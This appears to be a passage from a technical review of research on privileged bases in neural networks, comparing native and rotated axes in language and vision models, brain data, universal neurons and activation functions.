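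Some of the brain's axes correspond to selective responses to faces, places and food. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* that this could reflect the biological importance of these categories. The match with artificial networks counts against that as a complete explanation, because the networks have no biological needs. However, biological importance could still influence the networks through their training photographs, since people tend to photograph what matters to them.

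### Twelve language models

The layers in these vision networks mostly contain functions that act on each unit separately, so some agreement between units is unsurprising. Agreement would be more surprising in the residual stream of a language model, because its architecture leaves the axes nearly arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues tested the residual streams of 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of LLaMA-3.2, and one each of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. Mamba is a state-space model rather than a transformer, and processes text without attention.

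They first compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The inputs were 627 sentences, and each unit's response to a sentence was its average over the tokens. They rotated each model of a pair in turn and averaged the two results. The mean score was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap of 0.021 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027 and was positive for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest native score, 0.30, but their gap was about the same as the other pairs'.

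Next, they used fMRI recordings of people reading the same sentences in two experiments, one with eight participants and the other with six. They selected voxels in the brain's language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, and kept the 20% with the most repeatable responses. They never split a passage between the training and test sets, to prevent leakage.

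| Brain data | Native score | Rotated score | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| Experiment 3 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

All 12 models had lower scores after rotation in both experiments. The correlations are tiny partly because fMRI is noisy. The repeatability of the voxels' responses suggests that even a perfect prediction would have a correlation of only about 0.5. Noise lowers the native and rotated scores in roughly the same proportion, so the relative fall is a better measure of the effect than the absolute difference of 0.01 or 0.02. The relative fall was larger here than in the comparison between models, where the score fell by about 8%.

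The third set of targets were labelled features from five datasets. Three contain pairs of items, one correct and one incorrect: made-up words with different endings (Wug), sentences that test 12 kinds of grammatical rule (BLiMP), and statements about categories, such as "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other gems". The target was the label "correct" or "incorrect". The other two contain people's ratings of 13,372 words. The perceptual ratings cover six senses, and the affective ratings cover how pleasant, arousing and controllable the thing named is.

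| Feature | Mean native-random gap | Models with a positive gap | Score with the optimal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings (Wug) | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Affective ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

De Varda and colleagues also examined four depths for each of the eight targets. The mean gap was positive in all 32 combinations and statistically significant in 28, so it does not depend on one unusual layer. Among the grammatical rules, agreement and irregular word forms seemed to produce larger gaps than rules about sentence structure alone.

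### Why the sign of a match matters

Khosla and colleagues matched units by signed correlation, so a strong negative correlation did not count as a match. De Varda and colleagues used absolute correlation. When they repeated their analysis with signed matching, one conclusion changed, because the native basis's advantage in the brain data from the third experiment became marginal.

They traced the change to the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where all the units carry one dominant signal with the same sign. A voxel that responds in the opposite way correlates negatively with every native unit, so signed matching can't pair it with a good match. A random rotation gives about half of the new axes the opposite sign, so the voxel can be matched to one of those. The native basis therefore scores worse than the rotated one, even though flipping the sign of a unit would fix the problem.

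A simple model shows the size of the effect. In this model, the shared signal makes up 80% of the variance of each of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 units, and the rest is independent noise. A voxel has a correlation of −0.10 with the shared signal and none with the noise. Every native unit then has a correlation of about −0.09 with the voxel, whereas the best rotated axis reaches almost +0.10. Absolute matching raises the native score to 0.09, still slightly below the rotated score. Some rotated axes add up the shared signal from many units while the independent noise partly cancels, so they carry a purer version of the signal than any single unit. When units share a dominant signal, even absolute matching can therefore underestimate the native basis.

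Whether signed or absolute matching is appropriate depends on the layer. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their sign is part of what the units represent. In the residual stream, neither the architecture nor Adam favours one sign of a coordinate over the other, so two training runs could produce the same axes with different signs. Only absolute matching would count these axes as the same.

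### What the optimal rotation measures

De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they scored higher than random axes but well below the optimum. On the brain data, with all voxels in the language network included, the random, native and optimal scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. In both experiments, the native axes covered about a third of the distance from random to optimal. They fell much further short of the optimum for the other models and the labelled features.

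The optimal rotation is hard to match, particularly on the labelled features. A rotation can point an axis in any direction, so with a single target, the optimal rotation amounts to a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the units, fitted to predict the label. The score of 0.678 on Wug shows that a direction for correct word endings exists. For the native basis to do equally well, the model would need a single unit devoted to the distinction that the researchers chose to label, and it could lack that unit even if many of its other units had clear meanings.

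De Varda and colleagues also fitted one rotation to all 16 feature tasks together, since a separate optimal rotation for each task might have an unfair advantage over the native basis, which has to serve all tasks at once. The scores differed by at most 0.015 from those of the separate rotations. But the 16 tasks contain only 23 target variables, and even the smallest models have 768 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for 23 nearly perpendicular directions. The joint rotation shows that a single basis can fit all these features about as well as separate ones, but it does not identify a correct basis for the whole space, because any rotation of the remaining 745 or more axes would score the same.

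### How to read a small but consistent gap

The difference between correlations of 0.27 and 0.25 is negligible in one sense, since they account for about 7% and 6% of the variance in the matched unit. Most units in one model have no close counterpart in another.

The rotated score of 0.25 is high for a random baseline, however. If activations varied equally in every direction and a target unit were an exact linear function of the source model, the unit's correlations with the rotated axes would be the coordinates of a random unit vector. With 768 dimensions, the largest would be about 0.12 in absolute value, or about half the observed score. Anisotropy probably explains much of the difference, since rotated axes and target units can match through a few dominant signals that the models share. Such matches raise the baseline, which limits how far the native axes can exceed it.

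De Varda and colleagues standardised every column, apparently before the rotation. If so, the gap is unlikely to come from a single unit with very high variance, but standardising would not remove signals that many units share.

The published averages also do not show how the effect is distributed across units. A gap of 0.021 could mean that every unit matches slightly better in the native basis, or that 4% of the units match better by 0.5 and the rest behave like random axes. The difference matters for interpretability, because in the second case it would be worth finding the few units that recur.

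The gap is positive for all 12 pairs, which makes a true gap of zero unlikely but doesn't show that the gap is large. The p-value is 0.0005, the smallest possible for a two-sided test of this kind with 12 values. Every pair includes Pythia-160M, so the pairs are not fully independent evidence. The researchers also report a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰ for the score's steady decline as the rotation power α increases, but the intermediate rotations are not independent evidence.

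### Sparse readouts and growth during training

To explore what the native basis might be useful for, De Varda and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty, to predict each labelled feature from a layer's standardised units. In all 12 models, the kurtosis of the regression weights across units was higher in the native basis than in ten random rotations, for both the correct-or-incorrect labels and the word ratings.

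De Varda and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model reads each feature from a small subset of units. The regression supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers fitted the weights and the model's later layers may use different ones. A few large weights can also raise the kurtosis considerably even when hundreds of small ones contribute most of the prediction. A direct test would compare the accuracy from only the units with the largest weights with the accuracy from the same number of rotated axes. The researchers suggest that sparse readouts reduce interference between features, but acknowledge that they did not test this.

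The gap seems to come mostly from training. They followed pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed and data order through 29 checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the mean gap was 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero. By the last step (143,000), it had risen to 0.014, ranging from 0.009 to 0.017 across the five sizes. The largest increase came after about step 30,000.

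The outlier coordinates that McClendon and colleagues tracked in Pythia-410m had formed by about step 4,000. Most of the growth in the matching gap came much later, so the appearance of outliers probably does not explain it. A constant outlier also could not raise the score, because correlation does not depend on a unit's average value.

In all but the smallest model, the native, random and optimal scores, unlike the gap, peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, fell, and then partly recovered. In the two largest models, representational similarity, which depends only on geometry, increased throughout training. The overall match between single axes can therefore fall while the geometries of two models become more alike, and the native score alone would be a misleading measure of how privileged the axes are.

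### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

MLP neurons have a privileged basis by construction, so they offer a comparison with the residual stream. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in models trained from different seeds. They ran five GPT2-medium models on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron with the highest correlation in each of the other four, searching all layers.

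The best of 98,304 candidates will have some correlation with almost anything, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search with randomly mixed neurons, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = mean over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixed neuron).

This is a native-random gap for a single neuron. The mixtures come from multiplying each layer's activations by a matrix of Gaussian numbers. The matrix is not an exact rotation, but that matters little here because the search examines one axis at a time.

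| Model | Neurons with excess correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 1,253 of 98,304 (about 1.3%) |
| Pythia-160M | 1.26% |
| GPT2-small | 4.16% |

Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal and acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. On average, a universal neuron's best correlation in the most similar model was only 0.105 higher than its best correlation in the least similar model, so these neurons were not lucky matches with one particular model.

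Many universal neurons have clear meanings. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word, and for 18 of the 26 letters there is a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter by itself. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties or to topics such as places in Canada. Before the nonlinear function, the values of universal neurons have very high kurtosis over inputs, as expected of neurons that are usually inactive and occasionally very active. Most other neurons have a kurtosis of about 3 and almost no skew, so these two measures hardly distinguish them from random projections of the residual stream.

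In MLP layers, then, a small group of neurons recur almost unchanged and the large majority do not, but the average hides this difference. The residual stream could have a similar mixture. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual axis may inherit the tuning of a few MLP neurons that write mainly to it. They averaged over whole sentences, which would make such axes hard to detect, because a neuron that responds to one word contributes little to a sentence's average.

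Gurnee and colleagues regard the low percentage as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of a network's behaviour. But the percentage depends on how well neurons match across models. Under superposition, two models could represent the same rare features but group them differently into neurons. Their neurons would then correlate only moderately, even though each feature might still lie close to a few axes in both models.

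A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that universal neurons emerge early, become more common during training and usually remain universal, particularly in later layers. It also reports that setting them to zero changed the models' predictions, while setting all the other neurons to zero had minimal effect. If universal neurons are as rare as Gurnee and colleagues found, more than 95% of a model's MLP neurons could be set to zero with little effect, which would be surprising enough to need independent confirmation.

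### Are two training runs related by a uniform rotation?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, drew a conclusion that seems incompatible with shared axes. McCann compared the 512-dimensional residual streams of nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. For each pair, McCann used orthogonal Procrustes to find the orthogonal matrix R that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's. Comparing the first model with each of the other eight at seven places in the network gave 56 rotations.

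A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations very poorly, and from the middle layers onwards it did worse than always predicting the average activation. After the rotation R aligned the two models' activations, the SAE explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. McCann also found that R looked like a draw from the Haar measure. Its average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with about 32.00 expected for a random rotation, and its eigenvalues were spread around the unit circle as evenly as a random rotation's. McCann concluded that the bases of separately trained models are "uniform random orthogonal samples".

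However, units are numbered arbitrarily, so even two models with the same axes would generally store them in a different order. The matrix R between them would be a permutation, possibly with some sign flips. The two statistics are evidence of arbitrary axes only if a permutation would give different values.

For the distance, it would not. The squared distance between an n-by-n orthogonal matrix R and the identity is

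‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2 tr(R),

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a uniformly random rotation, this sum has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and the distance is close to √(2n). For a random permutation, the sum is the number of units that happen to keep their place, which is 1 on average. With n = 512, the expected distances are 32.00 and 31.97. Random sign flips bring the permutation's value to 32.00 as well. The distances that McCann reports include some slightly above 32, which a permutation without sign flips cannot produce, but a permutation with sign flips fits them as well as a random rotation does.

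The distance is informative when the order of the units is fixed, as it is within one training run. McCann compared the checkpoints of one Pythia-70m model at step 3,000 and at the final step, 143,000, and found a distance of 16.81. The formula gives an average of 0.72 for the diagonal entries of R, so a typical axis at the early checkpoint still corresponds largely to the same axis at the final one.

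The eigenvalues have the same weakness as the distance. A permutation consists of cycles, in which each unit takes the place of the next and the last takes the place of the first. A cycle of k units has k eigenvalues, spaced evenly around the unit circle. A random permutation of 512 units has about seven cycles on average, so its eigenvalues are also spread almost evenly.

McCann compared the eigenvalue angles with those of random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. With the study's sample sizes, the difference for a single matrix must reach about 0.06 to be significant at the 5% level. For a typical random permutation, the difference is at most about 0.013, so the test would give a high p-value for a permutation too. The reported p-values of about 1.000 are also a warning sign, because the test assumes independent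 values and the eigenvalues of a random rotation are spaced far more evenly than independent draws. Testing each rotation separately, as McCann did, does not solve this.

McCann does consider whether R simply reorders the units. The nearest permutation to R was at a distance of 29.6, only about 7% closer than the identity, which rules out an exact reordering because its distance would be 0. The paper attributes the 7% improvement to searching for the best permutation of a random matrix, but it gives no figure for the same search on random rotations. A rough calculation suggests that 29.6 is slightly closer than such a search would typically get. In a random 512-by-512 rotation, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.135, so no permutation can typically come closer than about 29.8. If the search also allowed sign flips, this limit would fall to about 29.6, but the requirement to use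 each axis only once would raise it again. A handful of axes that correspond almost exactly between the models would be enough to explain the difference. Simulating the search on random rotations could show whether chance alone accounts for the reported distance.

R may also look more random than the relationship between the models' main features. Procrustes assigns a direction to every dimension, including those along which the activations hardly vary, where the best fit depends largely on noise. Because the eigenvalues and the distance weight all 512 dimensions equally, two models could share their most active axes while R as a whole still resembled a uniformly random rotation.

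McCann also found that SAEs trained separately on two models had very similar decoder directions, with a mean best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with uniform rotations. If one model's activations were a randomly rotated copy of the other's, its dictionary should be rotated too, and the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder directions moved little during training.

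The SAE experiment cannot distinguish a reordering from a rotation either. Each encoder weight applies to a unit in a fixed position, so the SAE would also fail on reordered units, and Procrustes would correct both changes. To tell them apart, one could align the models with the best signed permutation and compare the SAE's reconstruction with its reconstruction under R.

Until someone does this, the matching scores are the better evidence about these models, because they don't depend on the order of the units and they include a rotated baseline. By these scores, the axes of separate training runs are much closer to McCann's description than to a shared basis. For pairs of Pythia models at the end of training, the native basis scored at most 0.017 higher than random ones, which is consistent with Brown and colleagues' conclusion that networks do not converge to a unique basis. But the gap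 was positive at all five model sizes and grew during training, so the axes are not completely arbitrary.

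## Nonlinearities before, after and inside the rotation

A function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the result of a rotation test depends on whether the rotation comes before or after that function. The result also depends on whether the network can adapt to the rotation.

### Four ways to use a rotation

Let z be a layer's pre-activation vector, the list of values the layer passes to its nonlinear function. Researchers use a random rotation Q in four ways.

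| Procedure | What researchers do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the outputs | Score the coordinates of Q·ReLU(z), leaving the network unchanged | Whether units score higher than other directions in the same space |
| Rotating the inputs | Score the coordinates of ReLU(Qz), leaving the network unchanged | Whether units score higher than other directions that pass through the same function |
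| Inserting a rotation | Put Q before the function in a trained network, then retrain the later layers | Whether the trained layer depends on the axes along which the function acts |
| Training with a rotation | Keep Q in the network from the first training step | Which part of the architecture or training makes axes special |

ReLU leaves the pre-activation vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2) unchanged. A clockwise rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 0). If the test rotates ReLU's outputs, these are the final vectors. They are still 1.41 apart, and the opposite rotation recovers the originals. If the test rotates ReLU's inputs, ReLU then turns both vectors into (2.83, 0), so no later computation on them can recover the difference.

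Inserting Q before the ReLU of a trained layer causes the same loss if the layer's weights are frozen. But if Q is there from the start of training, the network can learn QᵀW where an ordinary network would learn W. Since QQᵀW = W, the layer's output is then the same as without the rotation. This is why the transformers that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained with built-in rotations did as well as ordinary ones.

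### Rotated units that look worse because of their signs

Rotating the outputs preserves all the information, but it removes zeros and introduces negative values, as in the dog-and-cat example. A score that rewards sparsity or one-sided responses will fall even if the original units meant nothing.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a layer has 256 units whose pre-activations are independent standard Gaussians. Their distribution is the same in every rotated basis, so no axis is special before the ReLU. The table gives three statistics for one coordinate across many inputs. Skewness measures how one-sided a distribution is, and is 0 for a symmetric one.

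| Coordinates | Share of zeros | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native units, ReLU(z) | 50% | 1.64 | 5.4 |
| Rotated outputs, Q·ReLU(z) | 0% | Typically within 0.03 of 0 | About 3.03 |
| Rotated inputs, ReLU(Qz) | 50% | 1.64 | 5.4 |

Rotating the outputs produces a large native-random gap on all three statistics, while rotating the inputs produces none. The gap is real, since ReLU privileges the axes, but this layer has learned nothing, so the gap is not evidence that the units have meanings.

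Several controls can separate this effect from a loss of meaning. The simplest is to report results for rotations both before and after the nonlinearity. If the native units also score higher than units rotated before it, a change of sign or sparsity is unlikely to explain the difference. However, ReLU(Qz) may merge inputs that the trained layer kept apart, which could also lower the score.

One can also rotate the outputs and give each rotated axis a threshold that makes it active as often as a native unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues did this when they counted concept detectors, because they treated every axis as active at its top 0.5% of positions. The 80% fall in their count is therefore not simply an effect of denser activity. Some comparisons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) similarly apply a ReLU to each random direction.

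A third control measures the gap that the ReLU creates by itself. One draws synthetic pre-activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, applies the ReLU and repeats the test. Only the part of the real gap that exceeds the synthetic one is evidence of further structure.

Researchers can also randomise the weights instead of the activations. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of how neurons specialise, divides each neuron's incoming weights into blocks by the role of the inputs. Its baseline keeps the norm of each block but randomises the direction of the weights within the blocks under test. Fewer than one in four million active neurons counted as specialised under this baseline, far below the rates in trained networks. The baseline and the trained networks had the same nonlinear function and the same division of weight between blocks,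 so these can't explain the specialisation.

Godfrey and colleagues took a more direct approach and removed the ReLU. They repeated the concept-detector test on three networks trained on ImageNet: an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 without the ReLU that normally follows each residual sum, and a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. As the rotation increased, the share of interpretable units fell in the ordinary ResNet-50, stayed constant in the modified one and rose in the ConvNeXt.

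The fall therefore seems to depend on the ReLU. However, the two networks without it had far fewer concept detectors in every basis, so there was less room for a fall. The comparison also doesn't show how the ReLU produces the effect. The ReLU may cause training to align concepts with the units, or it may only give native units a one-sided response that scores well. Rotating the inputs of the ordinary ResNet-50's ReLU would help distinguish these explanations.

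### Rotations that later layers cannot undo

When a rotation is inserted into a network, its effect can be measured by the network's accuracy, so there is no need to choose an interpretability score. Godfrey and colleagues did this with a Myrtle CNN, a five-layer convolutional network, trained to about 87% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They transformed the pre-activations of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the training images).

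They compared random rotations with a control that reordered the channels at random and multiplied each by a random positive number. The control also changes the next layer's inputs, but it has the same effect whether applied before or after a ReLU, so the next layer can reverse it. Over ten trials, the rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than the control did. The damage therefore came from mixing the channels before the ReLU, and not merely from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs.

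Brown and colleagues repeated the operation through a whole network. They started with a Myrtle CNN that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, rotated the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained all the others. They then did the same with each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error grew with the number of rotated layers. It also grew when they rotated and froze only one layer, particularly a deep one, so accumulated rotations do not fully explain the damage.

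Rotating the layers increased the error about as much as replacing them with random, untrained weights, even though a rotated layer keeps much of what it learned. Multiplying its weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix preserves the singular values and their corresponding input directions. Only the axes along which the ReLU acts are different, and without the right axes, the rest of the learned structure gave little advantage over random weights.

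Brown and colleagues conclude that only certain bases lead to good representations. This holds for a layer that is already trained and frozen, but a network trained with the rotation in place could learn an equally good representation, with the relevant directions turned to fit the ReLU. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether single units have meanings, since inserting a rotation would degrade even a layer in which every unit mixed several concepts.

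The position of the ReLU can explain why this result differs from the AlexNet experiment of Zhou, Bau and colleagues, in which retrained layers did almost equally well on rotated and original activations. If the ReLU acts before the rotation, the next trainable matrix can undo the rotation, as long as nothing else acts on single channels in between. The very small drop in performance suggests that this was the order in AlexNet.

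### Moving the axes of the activation function

If the nonlinear function makes the axes special, moving its axes should move the representation with them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by training networks in which the function acts along directions other than the native axes. The generalised tanh is

σ(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ,

where the bᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. It measures the input along each bᵢ, applies tanh to the result and adds up the vectors. If the bᵢ are the native axes, this is the ordinary tanh.

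The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image to a short vector and then reconstruct it. Bird examined these activation vectors with a "spotlight", a cone that includes every direction within about 26 degrees of its centre. Bird turned the cone through a full circle in the plane of two chosen axes and recorded the share of vectors inside it at each angle. If the vectors cluster around the axes, the share peaks whenever the cone points along one.

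The main example was an autoencoder for handwritten digits with 24 units in its short vector. Clear peaks appeared along the bᵢ after training but not before. In a smaller autoencoder, Bird repeated the scan with the native axes and with random directions, and found no comparable peaks. In 24 dimensions, fewer than one in a billion random directions fall inside a given cone of this size, so chance cannot explain the clustering. No activation function acted before the short vector, so tanh squeezing the data into a box cannot explain it either.

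Activations therefore followed the function's axes and not those in which the computer stored the vector. But this is almost automatic if ordinary networks align with their own units. Let B be the matrix with the bᵢ as its rows. The function is then Bᵀtanh(Bx), and the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb B and Bᵀ. Bird used gradient descent with momentum and Gaussian initial weights, neither of which favours any axis, so the trained network should behave like a rotated copy of an ordinary tanh network. The experiment adds evidence that such networks do align with the function's axes, and that nothing else in the set-up favoured the storage axes. Adam does favour the axes in which the weights are stored, so its influence could compete with the function's.

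The clustering was also uneven. In some planes the cone contained around 90% of the images at its peak, and in many others almost none. If 90% of activation vectors lie within 26 degrees of one axis, they share a large common component, much like the nearly constant outlier coordinates in transformers. Part of the alignment may come from a few such components rather than from separate features on separate axes. However, Bird found individual axes whose values varied with image content, such as the presence of sky or water, though he chose these examples by hand.

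Activations can also avoid a privileged direction. Bird tried activation functions built on n + 1 evenly spaced directions in n dimensions. In small networks, activations gathered as far from these directions as possible, while in larger networks they gathered around them. The function determined which directions mattered, but not whether activations would align with them.

A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), compared ordinary tanh with an isotropic version that has no special directions. The isotropic version, tanh(|x|)·x/|x|, shortens a vector without changing its direction. The two functions are identical along the native axes and differ elsewhere. For example, both shorten the vector (2.83, 0) to a length of 0.99. The vector (2, 2) is equally long, so the isotropic version also shortens it to 0.99, but ordinary tanh shortens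 it only to 1.36.

Activations tended to form discrete clusters organised around the axes with ordinary tanh, but stayed continuous with the isotropic version. A similar comparison using variants of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, supported the same conclusion. Since only the activation function changed, this is better evidence that it causes the clustering than the moved axes were. But the experiments used small autoencoders, which Bird chose partly because a classifier's output layer has one unit per class and might impose axes of its own.

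### Special axes without an activation function

An elementwise function is one of several things that can make axes special. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) looked for specialised units in vision networks, including transformers whose layer outputs do not pass through a nonlinear function.

One study used a regularised linear regression to predict one person's fMRI responses to photographs from each network's units. It ranked the units by the size of their regression weights, then refitted the regression using only the highest-ranked ones. If a few specialised units carry most of the useful information, those units alone should predict nearly as well as the whole layer. The study repeated this with ten random rotations and with the principal components, which concentrate the variance in as few axes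 as possible.

In several networks, a small set of native units predicted the brain responses better than the same number of rotated axes. In some vision transformers, the native units did as well as the principal components. Transformers with the same architecture had more specialised units after training on captioned or unlabelled images than after supervised training on ImageNet categories.

The result shows that specialised units do not require a nonlinear function at the layer's output, but nonlinear functions inside the blocks that write to that output could still have an influence. The match with the principal components also suggests a less interesting possibility, that a few native units have very high variance. Standardising the units before the rotation would test this. The brain data come from only one person, so it is hard to know how general the pattern is.

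Robinson and Bonner's finding need not contradict the ResNet-50 experiment, in which the effect of rotation disappeared when the ReLU was removed. That experiment counted named concepts, and its networks learned from ImageNet labels, the kind of training that produced less specialisation in Robinson and Bonner's transformers. Robinson and Bonner suggest that the optimiser may be responsible for specialised units in layers without an activation function. De Varda and colleagues also found a native-random gap in such a space, the residual stream of language models, and mention the Adam optimiser as a possible source.

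Dropout is another candidate because it sets each unit to zero at random with some probability r during training, which treats the native axes differently from all other directions. Its effect is easiest to see in a model that otherwise has no special axes, such as the simplest network in Elhage and colleagues' study of superposition. That network compresses features x into a hidden vector h = Wx and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Replacing W with OW, for any orthogonal matrix O, rotates h but leaves the output unchanged, because (OW)ᵀOW = WᵀW.

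Adding dropout to h breaks this symmetry. When features are rare, low dropout rates push their directions away from the axes, while rates above about 50% align them with the axes.

| Dropout rate | Feature on one unit | Feature spread equally over two units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full signal 90%, none 10% | Full signal 81%, half 18%, none 1% |
| 60% | Full signal 40%, none 60% | Full signal 16%, half 48%, none 36% |

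At a low dropout rate, spreading a feature across two neurons almost eliminates the risk of losing it completely. At a high rate, spreading makes the full signal rare and half signals common, and the negative bias that filters out interference from other features may also remove the half signals. Dropout can therefore push features either away from the axes or toward them, and a test that looks only for alignment would miss the avoidance at low rates.

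The training loss can also fix the axes. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) describes a loss that requires the first coordinate to be useful alone, then the first two together, and so on up to the full vector. A rotation would move information between these groups and change the loss. Only the sign of each coordinate remains arbitrary, and the axes depend on the task the loss measures.

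### Whether training runs choose the same axes

A nonlinear function can make the axes privileged within each network without making different networks use them in the same way. Brown and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks from different random weights. For each layer, they searched for the reordering of one network's units that maximised their average correlation with the other's. If both networks had learned the same units in a different order, this average would be 1.

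The correlation stayed far below 1 and hardly changed as they widened a ResNet20 by a factor of up to 32. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. They concluded that training does not lead to a unique basis.

Successful weight averaging is poor evidence that two wide networks share axes, because wide networks seem to tolerate noise better. Earlier work had suggested that wide networks become nearly identical up to a reordering of units, since one can average their weights after a suitable reordering with little loss of accuracy. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also became less harmful with width when they did not reorder the units, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one.

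However, their comparison has no rotated baseline. Untrained networks may correlate well because their units all respond to a few broad signals, such as brightness, in which case any set of axes would match. The result is therefore compatible with Khosla and Williams's finding that native units in networks of this kind match each other better than rotated axes do, and axes that are more similar than chance can still be far from identical.

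Godfrey and colleagues reached a similar middle position by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. When the connection could be any linear map plus a constant, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale the channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. Much, but not all, of the information the later layers used was therefore available channel by channel.

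Networks that share their early blocks have much more similar axes in later layers. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. The correlation between the two networks' units in later layers rose significantly, both in ConvNeXt models and in vision transformers. They suspected that residual connections carry the axes of the early blocks forward without distortion. But a ResNet-20 with a fully linear residual stream gave much the same results as an ordinary one, so a linear stream does not seem to be the cause.

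Srivastava and colleagues tested whether sharing a reference network's axes helps performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss that either rewarded or penalised similarity, measured by soft matching, to a layer of the reference network. At every layer, the networks trained towards the reference were significantly more accurate than those trained away from it, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

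They interpret this as support for the idea that privileged axes improve performance when a network has nonlinear functions. But soft matching depends on the content of a representation as well as its axes. A network's score can fall because its useful features are rotated or because it never learned them, and only the first concerns the axes. Training towards the reference also gives a network information from one that has already learned the task. A better control would train some networks towards a randomly rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information along different axes.

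### When similar representations must share axes

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions two networks with similar representations must also have matching axes. They distinguish two kinds of similarity between the pre-activations of networks A and B. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant converts A's vectors into B's without merging any directions. In strong alignment, each coordinate of A matches a single coordinate of B except for scale.

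Weak alignment at one layer does not determine the axes, because any rotation is a linear map. The theorem requires weak alignment at two adjacent layers with an elementwise function between them. It applies to axes that the task uses. For a ReLU unit, this means that the unit's input is negative for some examples and positive for others, and that the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight.

The proof for ReLU depends on where the function bends. Suppose A has two units with pre-activations z₁ and z₂, and its next layer computes ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The slope of this sum changes along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, so these are its bends. If B has the same pre-activations rotated by 45 degrees, its next layer bends along the diagonals z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂ instead. A linear map between the next layers can stretch or combine values, but it cannot move a bend. The two networks can therefore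 be weakly aligned on both sides of the ReLU only if their bends coincide, meaning their used axes match.

By the theorem, if A reaches a given loss, at least m/d of its axes must match axes of B. Here m is the smallest number of used axes with which any network of this architecture can reach that loss, and d is the number of units in A's layer. For example, if a task requires 192 used axes and the layer has 256 units, at least 75% of A's axes must match. Harder tasks raise m, which is why Yamins and Nayebi conclude that hard tasks cause privileged axes.

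A second theorem extends this to earlier layers. If the networks are weakly aligned at their final layer and have no redundant units, then strong alignment spreads backwards through the network, except for a set of weights with zero probability under any smooth distribution. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training might still favour those exceptional weights.

Real networks are never exactly aligned, so both theorems have approximate versions in which small mismatches allow some axes to differ. The approximate versions include constants that nobody has calculated for a real architecture, so we cannot yet use them to predict how many axes should match. The share m/d is also unknown. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high in practice, but widening a layer increases d without making the task harder, so the guaranteed share can shrink. This would be consistent with Brown and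 colleagues' finding that wider networks do not converge on the same units.

In transformers, the theorem applies to the MLP neurons and, in a modified form, to attention heads. It does not apply to the residual stream, where no function acts on single coordinates. The small gap that de Varda and colleagues found there does not contradict the theorem, but it needs another explanation. The theorem also does not imply that shared axes have simple meanings, because matching units in two networks could represent the same mixture of features.

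### Structure in groups of units

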